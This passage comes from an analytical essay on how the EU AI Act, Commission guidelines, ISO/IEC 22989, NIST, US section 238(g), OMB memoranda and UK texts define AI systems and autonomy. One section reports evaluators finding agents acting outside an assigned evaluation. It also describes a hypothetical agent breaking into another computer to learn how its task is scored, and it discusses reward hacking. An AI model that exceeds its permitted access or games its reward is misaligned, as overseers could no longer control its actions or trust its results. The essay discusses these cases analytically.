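None of these examples is fully manual. The satellite system predicts traffic and allocates power and bandwidth as demand changes, with less human involvement than the ranking tool, which needs a recruiter to upload CVs. Yet of the two, only the ranking tool meets the definition. A provider checking whether the Act covers its product should therefore focus on the inference condition.

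That condition is difficult to apply because the Commission's examples conflict. It counts sorting, searching and matching among the operations by which knowledge-based systems reason, but it excludes databases that sort and filter. The difference is presumably that an expert system has encoded knowledge and a separate engine that draws conclusions from it. If so, a vendor could turn an excluded database into an AI system by moving its rules on degrees and years of experience into an expert system, even though people wrote all the rules in both versions. The guidelines also cite medical expert systems as a prominent example of AI and, a few pages later, as an example of "non-AI" systems.

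The Commission excludes a chess program that uses minimax, a method that looks ahead through possible moves on the assumption that the opponent will always choose the best reply. Yet it lists "search and optimisation methods" among the techniques that enable inference. Deep Blue, which the OECD gives as an example of a system that infers, worked largely by minimax. Under Recital 12, the definition should be closely aligned with the work of international organisations, but the Commission and the OECD disagree about whether this kind of program infers.

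Logistic regression is the case with the most at stake. This statistical method estimates the probability of an outcome, such as a borrower failing to repay, and banks have used it for decades to score credit applicants. In 2022 the Council of the EU named it in a recital as an example of machine learning. The final Act does not mention it. The guidelines mention it when excluding systems used to improve optimisation or to "accelerate and approximate" established methods "such as linear or logistic regression".

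That sentence is better read narrowly, as excluding systems that make such calculations faster. A bank could read it as taking its credit-scoring model outside the Act, but on the narrower reading, a model that learns from past loans who is likely to default remains an AI system. The European Commission explains elsewhere that supervised learning, meaning learning from examples with known answers, is an AI technique, and a regression trained on past loans fits that description. The Act also lists assessing people's creditworthiness as a high-risk use, and it would make little sense to exempt one of the main methods lenders use for it.

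### "Adjust autonomously their output"

In paragraph 41, which introduces the exclusions, the European Commission states that some systems can infer "in a narrow manner" but may still fall outside the definition because of their limited capacity to analyse patterns and "adjust autonomously their output". The Commission seems to require more autonomy here than in paragraph 20, where it set a very low minimum.

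Paragraph 41 of the Commission's guidelines would be a problem for a frozen ranking tool if "adjust" meant learning during use, since such a tool always ranks the same set of CVs in the same order. But paragraph 23 states that adaptiveness is "facultative and thus not a decisive condition", and under the Act a system "may" exhibit it. Non-binding guidelines cannot make an optional feature compulsory, so paragraph 41 is wrong if the Commission meant learning during use.

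"Adjust" could instead mean giving different outputs for different inputs. The frozen tool does that, since a new set of CVs produces a new ranking, but so does the spreadsheet, which the Commission wants to exclude. On this reading, only the capacity to "analyse patterns" could distinguish the tool from the spreadsheet, and "autonomously" would add nothing.

A third possibility is that the adjustment happens while developers build the system. During training, the ranking tool's model changed in response to hiring records, without anyone writing the new rules. This fits the Commission's statement that an element of the definition may be present in only one phase of a system's life. It also fits paragraph 48, which contrasts classical heuristics with machine-learning systems that adjust their models to data. But it does not fit expert systems, whose rules people write and update, even though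 recital 12 includes knowledge-based approaches.

The third reading is the least problematic for machine learning because it covers the frozen tool but excludes the spreadsheet. In paragraph 45, however, the Commission excludes systems whose automatic adjustments only improve their computing performance, and contrasts them with systems that can adjust their "decision making models in an intelligent way". A provider of a frozen product might quote that line to argue that its product falls outside the definition. It would still have to explain why the Act makes adaptiveness optional, and a court would probably give more weight to the Act.

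### Legal certainty against flexibility

Besides these contradictions, the Commission's guidelines contain two criteria that fall short of the legal certainty Schuett asks for.

The European Commission treats long-established use of a system as a sign that it does only basic data processing. But a hiring method does not become safer for job applicants because employers have used it for many years. The Commission also does not specify how many years are enough, so a technique that counts as AI today might later fall outside the definition even if neither the technique nor the law changes.

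The second is performance, since the exclusion for simple prediction depends on how well a system performs, not on how its developer built it. Suppose a vendor trains a large neural network to predict which applicants will stay in a job, and its predictions are no better than using the average for past recruits. Read literally, the exclusion covers this product because of its poor performance, as the text does not limit the exclusion to simple methods. The Commission surely had simple baselines in mind, and a sensible authority would look at how the vendor built the network.

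The Commission argues for judging each system individually instead of publishing a full list because AI systems vary and change quickly. The call in Recital 12 for flexibility as well as legal certainty supports this approach.

The drafting history partly supports this argument. The 2021 proposal listed techniques, which offered more certainty, but governments complained that the list covered too much. Any list would also have needed regular updating. An open definition can cover a new method from the day a company starts selling it, and providers cannot avoid the Act just by renaming a technique.

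Flexibility is a good reason to keep the definition open, but it does not justify conflicting examples in the guidelines. The Commission can revise non-binding guidelines much more easily than the Parliament and the Council can amend the Act, so it risks little by giving firm answers. It could state whether a credit-scoring model trained by logistic regression is an AI system, and correct the answer later if it proves wrong. Until it does, the uncertainty mainly burdens providers of simple tools in high-risk areas and the people those tools assess, rather than providers of large language models, which clearly meet the definition.

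### The Court of Justice and the 2026 amendments

The Court of Justice of the European Union, which has the final word on these questions, does not appear to have interpreted Article 3(1) yet. National courts have begun to send it questions about the Act.

In November 2024 a court in Sofia referred Case C-806/24 to the CJEU, in which a telecoms company is suing a customer over unpaid bills. According to Inside Global Tech's *CJEU Receives Questions on the AI Act Relating to Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the customer argues that the company's automatic calculation of fees falls under Article 86(1) of the Act, which gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk AI systems. The first question in EUR-Lex's *Case C-806/24, YETTEL BULGARIA* (2025) is whether consumers may learn how the company automatically generated its invoices and which parameters it used.

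The definition affects this case only indirectly. Software that multiplies minutes by a tariff has autonomy in the AI Act's sense, since it produces bills without human involvement. On the Commission's reading, it would still be basic data processing, so Article 86 would not apply. The Court could confirm this, or it could avoid the issue because Article 86 began to apply only in August 2026, well after the dispute arose.

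According to EU Law Radar, one question in another Bulgarian reference, Case C-245/25, is whether an expert satisfies the right to an explanation by checking the result of an AI system or algorithm against professional knowledge. This question, too, is more about what explanation people can demand than about the meaning of "AI system".

A question reported in MLex's *Bulgarian questions on 'high-risk AI' reach top EU court* (2026) could bring the Court closer to interpreting Article 3(1). The question is whether the term "high-risk AI system" covers software that automatically simulates a road accident from data entered by an expert. To be a high-risk AI system, the software must first be an AI system. The expert's role would not take it outside that definition, since the software produces the simulation by itself. Whether it qualifies would depend on how it produces the simulation. If it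 only applies equations of motion written by programmers, it probably fails the inference condition. If it uses machine learning merely to speed up those equations, the Commission's guidelines would also exclude it. A model that had learned from past accidents how vehicles collide would be much more likely to qualify.

EU lawmakers could have clarified the definition themselves in 2026, when they passed the Digital Omnibus on AI. The amendments entered into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). In the text that the Parliament approved in June, reproduced in the Council of the EU's *Outcome of the European Parliament's first reading* (2026), the changes to Article 3 add definitions of smaller companies and narrow the term "safety component", which helps to determine whether AI in a product is high-risk. Lawmakers found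 the old definition of "safety component" too unclear and feared that it made too many systems high-risk. Under the new text, a component has a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, so automating a task for convenience is not enough.

The Omnibus left the definition of an AI system unchanged, including the phrase on autonomy. One detail of the July 2025 guidelines is now out of date, however. A footnote gives 2 August 2026 as the cut-off under the transitional rule for systems already on the market, but the Omnibus postponed that date for high-risk systems.

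## Changing one's own goals in the ISO standard, and the NIST definition

A ranking tool that rejects applicants overnight without supervision is highly autonomous in the AI Act's sense. Under ISO/IEC 22989 it has no autonomy, because it cannot change its own goal. A firm that copies the phrase "not autonomous" from an ISO document into one about the AI Act can therefore make a false claim, even if the phrase was accurate in the original. NIST cites the ISO standard as a source for its definition of an AI system but keeps the OECD's word "autonomy".

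### Autonomy, automation and heteronomy

The ISO definitions come from ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), better known by its number, 22989.

| Term | Definition |
|---|---|
| Autonomy | A system is "capable of modifying its intended domain of use or goal", and can do so "without external intervention, control or oversight" |
| Automation | A process or system "functions without human intervention" under specified conditions |
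| Heteronomy | A system operates "under the constraint of external intervention, control or oversight" |

Autonomy literally means self-rule, and heteronomy means rule by another. Automation concerns only whether people intervene while the system works, so a system can be both automated and heteronomous. For example, a ranking tool that a scheduling program starts every night runs without human intervention but under the control of another machine.

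ISO/IEC uses "automation" where other texts use "autonomy". A note to its definition of an AI system says these systems "are designed to operate with varying levels of automation", which matches the OECD's 2019 sentence except for the last word. The change looks deliberate, since an annex to the standard maps its account of an AI system's life cycle onto the OECD's. The standard also defines an AI agent as an "automated entity" that senses its environment and acts to achieve its goals. Unless an agent can also change its goal, it is therefore only automated, even if it plans every step by itself.

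The ISO/IEC vocabulary's definition of an AI system requires "human-defined objectives". Read strictly, this means that a system that replaced its goal with one of its own would stop being an AI system just as it became autonomous, because no human had defined the new goal. The sensible solution is to look at the objectives people set at the start, but the definition does not specify this.

There is a good argument for using "autonomy" narrowly. *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), from the engineering standards body SAE, calls "autonomous" a misnomer for automated driving, partly because in law autonomy means the capacity for self-governance. A car that drives itself to the address its passenger entered does not govern itself in that sense.

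The argument against ISO's definition is that few others use the word this way. bidt's *Autonomous systems*, a glossary entry from a German research institute, points out that it contradicts several others in which people set the goal in advance. One of these, from the German academy acatech, calls a system autonomous only if it can reach a predetermined goal independently, without human control or detailed programming. The ranking tool could meet acatech's definition but not ISO's.

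### The scale in clause 5.13

Clause 5.13 of the standard grades systems by how much they do without outside intervention. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024), a paper on general-purpose AI, lists the six levels. The table adds a hiring example for each level and shows whether that example meets the AI Act's autonomy condition as the European Commission interprets it.

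| Level | Meaning | Example in hiring | AI Act's autonomy condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| No automation | The operator fully controls the system | A recruiter drags name cards into order on a screen | Fails |
| Assistance | The system assists an operator | The tool suggests a score while the recruiter reads each CV | Meets |
| Partial automation | Some sub-functions run by themselves, under an external agent's control | The tool scores work history, and the recruiter controls the rest | Meets |
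| Conditional automation | The system performs a specific task continuously, and an external agent is ready to take over | The tool sorts applications all day, and a recruiter takes over unusual cases | Meets |
| High automation | The system performs parts of its mission without external intervention | The tool rejects half the applicants, and recruiters interview the others | Meets |
| Full automation | The system can perform its entire mission without external intervention | The tool ranks applicants, interviews them by chat and sends the offer | Meets |

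The names of the ISO standard's automation levels closely follow SAE's levels of driving automation. Autonomy in the ISO sense goes beyond the top level, because a system at that level performs its whole mission alone but does not choose it.

Systems on the scale therefore count as heteronomous, even those at the top. The AI Standards Hub cites a draft of the same table in its description of an ISO project on controllability, where heteronomous systems range from no external control to direct control. This is odd, because a system under no external control seems to lack the constraint that defines heteronomy. The likely explanation is that the person who set the mission still constrains the system, even if nobody intervenes afterwards.

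A system's level of automation under the ISO standard also depends on how its provider describes the mission. If the overnight tool's mission is to cut 400 applications to 200, it has full automation. If the mission is to fill the post, it has only high automation, because recruiters do the remaining work. The tool could therefore be highly automated under ISO even though its nightly run would belong at the fully autonomous end of the European Commission's range.

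The "external agent" on the ISO scale does not have to be a person. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* explains that the level of supervision does not depend on the kind of entity that supervises, which may be a rule-based program. If such a program were set up to stop the ranking tool when the tool rejects too many women, the tool could count as conditionally automated even though no person takes part. A provider therefore cannot use that label to show that it has arranged human oversight.

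The same paper presents the scale as a way to grade the supervision of "autonomous AI systems", although no system on the scale is autonomous in ISO's sense. Even specialists who cite the standard do not always use its terms.

### NIST's choice between two sources

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) states that it adapted its definition from the OECD's 2019 Recommendation and ISO/IEC 22989. The two sources differ on the last item in this table.

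| Element | OECD, 2019 | ISO/IEC 22989 | NIST, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of system | Machine-based | Engineered | "engineered or machine-based" |
| Objectives | Human-defined | Human-defined | "a given set of objectives" |
| Outputs | Predictions, recommendations, decisions | Content, forecasts, recommendations, decisions | Predictions, recommendations, decisions |
| What varies | Levels of autonomy | Levels of automation | Levels of autonomy |

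The NIST definition does not explain "autonomy". A reader who looked the word up in the ISO standard that NIST cites would conclude that developers design AI systems to change their own goals to varying degrees. NIST can hardly have meant that, since the description would not fit a spam filter. "Autonomy" makes sense in the NIST definition only if it has the OECD's meaning.

NIST also left out "human-defined", which both of its sources contain and which the OECD removed later that year. NIST prepared the framework under the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 but did not use that statute's definition, which includes "human-defined objectives" and does not mention autonomy.

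### Full autonomy for unmanned vehicles

NIST had worked on a more precise meaning of autonomy two decades earlier. In July 2003 it hosted the first workshop of a group that wanted common terms for the autonomy of unmanned systems, such as robots and pilotless vehicles. The group published its first list of terms in January 2004 to support the US Army's Future Combat Systems programme, which then involved the Defense Department's largest planned collection of robots. A 2008 version added terms for search and rescue and for manufacturing.

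*Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) quotes NIST's 2005 guidance that a fully autonomous system should "accomplish its mission, within a defined scope, without human intervention". A longer version of the definition, in the National Academies' *Leveraging Unmanned Systems for Coast Guard Missions* (2020), specifies that the mission is assigned and that the system adapts to operational and environmental conditions.

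Apart from that adaptation, this is almost exactly what ISO calls full automation. NIST's general definition of autonomy for unmanned systems, which bidt quotes, refers to goals "as assigned by its human operator(s)" or by another system, and in ISO's terms an assigned goal is a sign of heteronomy.

An army might send a robot to clear mines from a marked field. If the robot finishes the job without help, it is fully autonomous under the NIST definition but fully automated under the ISO standard. If it leaves the field and starts guarding a bridge instead, it is outside the "defined scope" in NIST's definition of full autonomy, but it may have shown the ability to change its own goals that the ISO standard requires for autonomy.

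The older NIST meaning also differs from the AI Act's. According to Cihon and colleagues, NIST described levels of autonomy by factors that include the complexity of the mission and the difficulty of the environment. An unattended payroll program would have a low level of autonomy by that standard because its task is simple and its environment is predictable. Under the AI Act, only independence from people matters, and the program is highly independent.

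### Revisions in progress

ISO/IEC and NIST are both revising their texts, but the published plans do not change the meaning of autonomy. Voting closed in November 2025 on ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology — Amendment 1*, a draft amendment about generative AI. The draft text, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2025), adds terms such as "foundation model" and "prompt", but does not change clause 5.13 or the definitions of autonomy, automation and heteronomy.

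The responsible committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (2024), set 26 October 2026 as its target for publishing the amendment, but in April 2026 the listing for the European edition gave a publication date of 17 March 2027. The committee's work programme also includes a second amendment, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology — Amendment 2*, registered in October 2025. The public entry does not give the amendment's subject.

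In August 2026 NIST was still revising its framework, according to a notice on its website. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had instructed the agency to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change. Removing them would not require a new definition of an AI system.

### Using ISO or NIST terms to comply with a law

The vocabulary of ISO/IEC 22989 does not match EU law on autonomy, though a firm might assume it does because the standard is also a European one, EN ISO/IEC 22989:2023. The vendor of the ranking tool could truthfully write in its technical file that the product is "not autonomous within the meaning of ISO/IEC 22989", but this would have no bearing on whether the AI Act applies.

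The same sentence could do more harm in a risk assessment. The draft European standard on risk management requires providers to consider a system's level of autonomy when they identify its risks, according to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026). A vendor who entered "none", in the ISO sense, might never examine the risk of wrong rejections that nobody reviews.

Contracts carry a similar risk for the employer. If the contract adopts the ISO definitions, the vendor can promise that the tool "does not operate autonomously" and keep that promise even if the tool rejects 200 people overnight. An employer who wants a recruiter to check each rejection should write that into the contract.

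NIST's vocabulary is easier to apply to the AI Act, since both describe AI systems as "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy". The remaining difference is that only the Act requires inference. A firm that lists its AI systems by the NIST definition may therefore include a spreadsheet formula that projects sales, which the Act would exclude. This creates some unnecessary paperwork, but the list is unlikely to miss a system that the Act covers. A firm that used NIST's older definition of autonomy, written for unmanned systems, could miss some, because it might not regard a simple ranking tool as autonomous.

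Replacing "autonomous" with a level of autonomy does not remove all the ambiguity. In a survey experiment, CSET's *Classifying AI Systems* found that people could classify a system's impact accurately but struggled to assign its level of autonomy consistently. Nannini and colleagues avoid part of the confusion by stating that "full autonomy" in their paper means the fifth level of the ISO scale, not the ability to change goals. A provider can be clearer by recording which outputs take effect without a person's approval and, separately, who can change the system's task.

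### Whether any system changes its own goals

In a footnote, Nannini and colleagues call a system with autonomy in the ISO sense "the domain of science fiction", but they do not argue for this. Whether they are right depends largely on what counts as a goal, a word that ISO/IEC does not define among its general AI terms.

Goals usually serve other goals, so what the ISO definition covers depends on which goals count. A heating controller that lowers its target temperature when the house is empty changes a goal without anyone's intervention. If that goal counts, autonomy in the ISO sense is common. But the controller lowers the temperature to save energy, which is what its owner wanted. If only the highest goal counts, the controller has not changed its goal, and it is hard to name any system that clearly qualifies.

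The OECD's view that every system's objectives trace back to a human doesn't address whether a system can change those objectives later, which is the subject of the ISO definition. A system could start with a human's objective and then change it, so the OECD's view supports Nannini and colleagues less than it seems to.

The OECD also accepts that systems can form sub-objectives and set objectives for other systems. Cihon and colleagues describe a feature of the AutoGen software framework that can let a system create unlimited new agents to complete a task. Each new agent takes its goal from another machine, so it is heteronomous. The group as a whole generates goals internally, though still for the user's task. Whether a system counts as autonomous under the ISO definition can therefore depend on where someone draws the system's boundary.

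Systems that discover their objectives gradually are a weaker case of changing one's own goals. The OECD's example is a recommender system that learns what each user prefers. It updates its estimate of the user's wishes while still aiming to satisfy them.

The ISO definition also covers a system that can modify its "intended domain of use". People decide what that domain is, so a system does not necessarily modify it by gaining abilities its developers did not envisage, which the OECD notes can happen through further training. For example, a hiring tool that starts scoring tenants has gone beyond its intended domain without necessarily modifying it, and if a landlord gave it the tenants' files, the landlord made the change.

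In August 2026, METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, reported that OpenAI agents had acted outside the evaluation assigned to them. The agents may have changed their goal, or they may have found an unforeseen way to reach the goal they were given.

The difference is hard to observe from an agent's actions. For example, a developer might ask an agent to solve a security puzzle for points, and the agent might break into another computer to learn how the scoring works. The break-in was a means to the agent's goal if that goal was to earn points, but if the goal was to solve the puzzle within the rules, the agent gave up part of it.

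The agent may also never have had the goal its developer intended. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025), a position paper that accepts autonomous AI but opposes full autonomy, lists "reward hacking" among the risks of systems that learn. A system that hacks its reward obtains high rewards through unintended behaviour. It may have pursued rewards from the beginning, in which case its goal was wrong but did not change.

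A useful experiment would be to remove the reward and see whether the agent continues. If it stops, the behaviour was probably a means to the reward. If it continues when the behaviour no longer helps with the task, that is some evidence of a separate goal, though the behaviour might also be a habit from training.

Without such evidence, the simpler explanation for an agent leaving its assigned task is that it is pursuing its original goal by unforeseen means. "Science fiction" is still too strong, because the ISO definition requires only that a system be able to change its goal, and it is difficult to prove that an advanced agent lacks that ability.

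Taken literally, the words "without external [...] oversight" could mean that no agent is autonomous while its developer monitors it, whatever goals it forms. A firm could then avoid the label "autonomous" by having someone monitor the agent. It makes more sense to ask whether the agent could change its goal without anyone's help or permission, even if someone is watching.

In *Autonomy*, Wheeler connects self-generated goals with the idea of a superintelligence whose interests diverge radically from humanity's, but suggests that a different class of autonomous AI systems is arguably more pressing. The AI Act's meaning of autonomy covers an agent that breaks into a computer without human involvement, whatever the explanation for its behaviour. If a law used the ISO meaning to decide which systems it covers, anyone applying it would first have to establish whether the agent could change its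 goal.

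## Acting in unpredictable circumstances in US and UK texts

In the ISO standard, autonomy depends on whether a system could change its own goal. Under a US defence statute of 2018, it depends on whether the system works in unpredictable circumstances without much supervision. The UK government and the European Parliament also linked autonomy to unpredictability, but of the system's own decisions rather than its circumstances. These differences have had little effect on which systems a law covers, because a system can qualify as AI under the US statute in several other ways, and the UK and European texts were not binding.

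### The five limbs of section 238(g)

Congress defined artificial intelligence in section 238(g) of its annual defence act for fiscal year 2019, which bears the name of Senator John S. McCain and became law in August 2018. The definition applies only to section 238, which deals with the Defense Department's work on AI. That section also required the Secretary of Defense to produce a definition within a year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2019), so Congress may have meant its own wording to be temporary. Congress's wording has lasted, however, and Aspen Digital's handbook of AI definitions, *Defining Technologies of our Time* (2026), describes it as the definition that lawmakers most often adopt unchanged by reference.

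The definition does not contain the word "autonomy". The idea appears in the first of its five parts, or limbs. This limb covers an artificial system if it does its tasks "under varying and unpredictable circumstances without significant human oversight", or if it can learn from experience and gets better when it receives data. As a formula, a system meets the limb if

(V ∧ U ∧ ¬O) ∨ (L ∧ I)

where ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or", ¬ means "not", and the letters stand for these statements:

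- V: the system performs tasks in varying circumstances
- U: those circumstances are unpredictable
- O: people exercise significant oversight
- L: the system can learn from experience
- I: its performance improves when it receives data

A learning system qualifies however closely people supervise it, because Congress wrote "or that can learn". The "or" makes learning a separate way to qualify, and the repeated "that" makes the oversight condition apply only to the part about circumstances.

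A system falls outside this limb of the definition only if it fails both halves. It fails the first if its circumstances are not both varying and unpredictable, or if it operates under significant human oversight. It fails the second if it cannot both learn from experience and improve its performance when exposed to data sets. If an employer has a recruiter check every ranking a hiring tool produces, the tool is under significant human oversight and fails the first half. It could still qualify under the second if a tool that learned only before it was sold counts as one that "can learn".

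The other four limbs do not mention circumstances or oversight at all.

| Limb | What it covers | Does the ranking tool meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Systems that solve tasks requiring human-like abilities, such as perception, planning or communication | Probably, if judging applications requires human-like cognition |
| 3 | Systems "designed to think or act like a human", including neural networks | Probably, if it is a neural network |
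| 4 | Techniques, including machine learning, designed "to approximate a cognitive task" | Yes, since its developer trained it to approximate a recruiter's judgement |
| 5 | Systems "designed to act rationally", including software agents and robots that achieve goals | Arguable, since it ranks applicants but takes no further action |

Software that meets any one of the five limbs counts as AI. Failing all five does not prove that software is not AI, because Congress introduced the list with the word "includes". A vendor that shows its tool works under close supervision in a stable setting has therefore ruled out only half of one limb.

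In *John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act*, a commentary in Aspen Digital's handbook, Dalton objects that the definition has no thresholds. Congress did not specify how much oversight is "significant", so it is unclear whether a recruiter who spot-checks ten of 400 rankings provides enough. Dalton also finds that the parts of the definition overlap and may cover conventional automation. This breadth suited a department that wanted to coordinate and fund many kinds of project, but Dalton considers it a problem in regulation, which needs more precision.

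Congress may renumber the definition. Harrigan (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, proposed moving it from subsection (g) to (h). The wording would stay the same, but the move could confuse readers of the many documents that cite "238(g)". The proposal would also define artificial general intelligence as AI that matches human experts in many domains, including "model autonomy", which it does not explain.

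### Circumstances, outputs and foresight

"Unpredictable" can describe the circumstances a system encounters, the output it produces, or the gap between what it does and what its developer intended. A system can be unpredictable in one of these ways but not the others.

| Software | Circumstances | Output for a known input | Developer's foresight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll program | Predictable | Predictable | Developer planned the behaviour |
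| Airbag controller with a fixed threshold | Unpredictable, since nobody knows when a crash will come | Predictable | Developer planned the behaviour |
| Lottery-number generator | Predictable | Unpredictable by design | Developer planned the randomness |
| Trained ranking tool | Arguable, since the CVs are new but the task is not | Repeatable, but hard to work out without running the tool | Incomplete, since the tool may have learned to mark down career breaks |

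Section 238(g) is about the circumstances in which a system acts. The UK government's 2023 text is mainly about outputs and foresight, and the European Parliament's 2020 text is about foresight.

Operating in unpredictable circumstances is a poor sign of AI, because many simple machines do it. Taken literally, the first part of the definition in section 238(g) covers an airbag controller, because crashes vary, nobody can predict them, and no person supervises the controller in the fraction of a second when it acts. But a program that searches for mathematical proofs from fixed axioms works in entirely predictable circumstances, so it would have to qualify as AI under another part of the definition, however capable it is.

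### How the White House budget office applies the definition

The definition in section 238(g) is now used well beyond the Defense Department. The AI in Government Act of 2020 adopted it and told the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to issue guidance on how federal agencies use AI. OMB's *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024), a response to public comments on its memorandum M-24-10, cites that act as the reason for using the definition. One commenter had called the definition too narrow and inconsistent with President Biden's executive order on AI, which used the one in 15 U.S.C. 9401(3). Others wanted OMB to name automated decision-making systems explicitly, but OMB declined because such systems do not always rely on AI.

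Dalton writes that section 238(g) does not bind other federal agencies. This is true of the section alone, but the 2020 act and OMB's memoranda have extended its definition to most of the executive branch.

*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), the memorandum known as M-25-21, replaced M-24-10 and kept the definition. OMB has since issued other guidance, such as *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (OMB, 2025), which concerns the language models that agencies buy. The government's personnel office still treated M-25-21 as current policy in August 2026.

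Vought's memorandum contains four notes on how to read the definition:

- It includes machine learning of every kind, and generative AI.
- It excludes "robotic process automation", meaning software that repeats clerical steps, and other systems "whose behavior is defined only by human-defined rules". It also excludes systems that learn only to repeat an observed practice exactly.
- No system is too simple to qualify. Covington's *OMB issues first Trump 2.0-era requirements* (2025) notes that the Biden-era memoranda had the same rule.
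- It includes systems that are "fully autonomous, partially autonomous, and not autonomous", whether or not people oversee them.

The inclusion of systems that are "not autonomous" does not contradict the statute, because a lack of human oversight matters in only half of one limb of the statutory definition. M-25-21 does not define "autonomous", but the same note mentions human oversight separately, so the word presumably means something other than "unsupervised". M-25-21 covers systems regardless of their autonomy, so a vendor cannot exclude a product by proving that it has none.

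The exclusion of rule-based systems is harder to reconcile with section 238(g). A program that plans delivery routes by handwritten rules arguably solves a task requiring human-like planning, which would satisfy the second limb. If the two texts conflict, the statute prevails. But a court is unlikely to have to decide this, because the memorandum governs only agencies' own use of AI and creates no rights for the public. The exclusion also fixes the most obvious way in which the statute is too broad, because it leaves out devices such as an airbag controller with a fixed threshold, which follows only human-defined rules.

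OMB and the European Commission draw the line between AI and ordinary software in different places.

| Software | M-25-21 | European Commission's reading of the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Database that drops applicants without a degree | Excluded | Excluded |
| Expert system that applies rules written by recruitment specialists | Excluded | Included, as a knowledge-based approach |
| Score based on the average performance of past recruits from the same university | Arguably included, since the scores come from data and no system is too simple | Possibly excluded, as simple prediction |
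| Trained ranking tool whose shortlists a recruiter approves | Included | Included |

Autonomy does not explain any of these results. M-25-21 excludes the expert system because people wrote its rules, even though it works as independently as the trained tool.

### What agencies must do for covered systems

Most federal agencies must send OMB a list of their AI uses every year and publish a version of it, but the Defense Department, for which Congress wrote the definition, is exempt. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) told agencies to apply section 238(g) together with the notes in M-25-21, and to include any use they were unsure about. Agencies could report twenty common uses collectively, such as sorting incoming emails or unlocking a phone by face recognition. The 2025 inventory contained 3,611 individual uses from 56 agencies, more than double the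 1,757 a year before, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026).

Agencies must also appoint a chief AI officer and develop a policy on generative AI. The heavier duties apply only to "high-impact" AI, whose output is "a principal basis" for decisions or actions that significantly affect people's rights, safety or access to things such as employment and credit. Before using such a system, an agency must test it and assess its impact. It must then monitor the system's performance, train its operators, arrange suitable human oversight and, where appropriate, offer affected people a human review and a chance to appeal. Agencies had until April 2026 to adopt these practices, and must stop using high-impact AI that does not comply. Chief AI officers can waive individual requirements, and small, temporary pilots are exempt.

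M-25-21 presumes that AI for pre-employment screening is high-impact if it serves as a principal basis for a decision. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (Kupor, 2026), guidance from the director of the personnel office, narrows this presumption considerably. In Kupor's view, AI output is generally not a principal basis if an official independently reviews the underlying record and decides on that evidence. Human oversight alone is not enough, and the agency must treat the use as high-impact if officials merely approve the tool's output. Kupor applies similar reasoning to tools that rank applicants, provided that, among other conditions, an official reviews and certifies the results.

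In FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026), Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, objects that a tool can strongly influence who gets a job without being subject to the testing and monitoring requirements.

The objection is strong for ranking tools. An official who studied all 400 applications independently would save little time by using the ranking, while one who studied only the top twenty would rely on the tool to reject the other 380. By Kupor's own reasoning, the second use should count as high-impact. Agencies may not all agree, since FedScoop has found substantial variation in which uses they disclose as high-impact.

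Human involvement affects duties more in the US federal system than in the AI Act. Under M-25-21, human involvement cannot take a tool outside the definition of AI, but an official's independent review can keep the tool out of the high-impact category. The AI Act's high-risk label depends instead on the system's intended purpose.

### The UK meaning: decisions without human intent or control

The UK government's white paper *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), published in March, described AI by two characteristics, adaptivity and autonomy, instead of giving a fixed legal definition. Inside Global Tech's *UK Government Adopts a Pro-Innovation Approach to AI Regulation* (2023) describes autonomous systems as able to handle complex tasks automatically and to make decisions "without the express intent or ongoing control of a human". Adaptive systems infer patterns in data that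 their programmers often could not easily see or envisage.

The "or" in the phrase on autonomy works differently from the one in section 238(g). "Without A or B" normally means without either, so a system is autonomous only if nobody expressly intended its decision and nobody controls it as it works. A payroll program runs without ongoing control, but someone expressly intended every calculation, so it is not autonomous on this reading. The ranking tool is autonomous because nobody decided in advance to put a particular applicant in 381st place. If the absence of either intent or control were enough, the payroll program would be autonomous too, and "autonomous" would cover almost all unattended software, as it does in the AI Act.

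The British government chose these two characteristics because of the problems they cause. According to the law firm RPC's *The "Unicorn Kingdom's" AI White Paper*, together they make a system's outputs difficult to explain, predict or control, and make it hard to allocate responsibility for them. Center for Data Innovation's *An Overview of the UK's New Approach to AI* (2023) links the problem of responsibility to autonomy in particular. This reasoning does not depend on the circumstances in which a system works. A ranking tool that processes nearly identical applications every week could still be autonomous if it weighed them in a way nobody had intended.

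The UK government did not put the white paper's definition of AI into law. It left existing regulators to apply general principles in their own fields and kept the freedom to adapt the definition. The white paper treated autonomy as a feature of AI in general, but the government's 2024 response to the consultation listed "autonomy risks" as a kind of danger, alongside societal harms and misuse. After the July 2024 election, the new Labour government promised requirements for developers of the most powerful AI models, but a year later it had not published a bill.

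### The European Parliament's 2020 definition

The European Parliament used a related idea in its resolution of 20 October 2020 on civil liability for AI, which asked the European Commission to propose a law. The resolution defines an autonomous system as one that interprets input and uses predetermined instructions "without being limited to such instructions". The system's behaviour is still constrained by the goal it was given and by its developer's other design choices.

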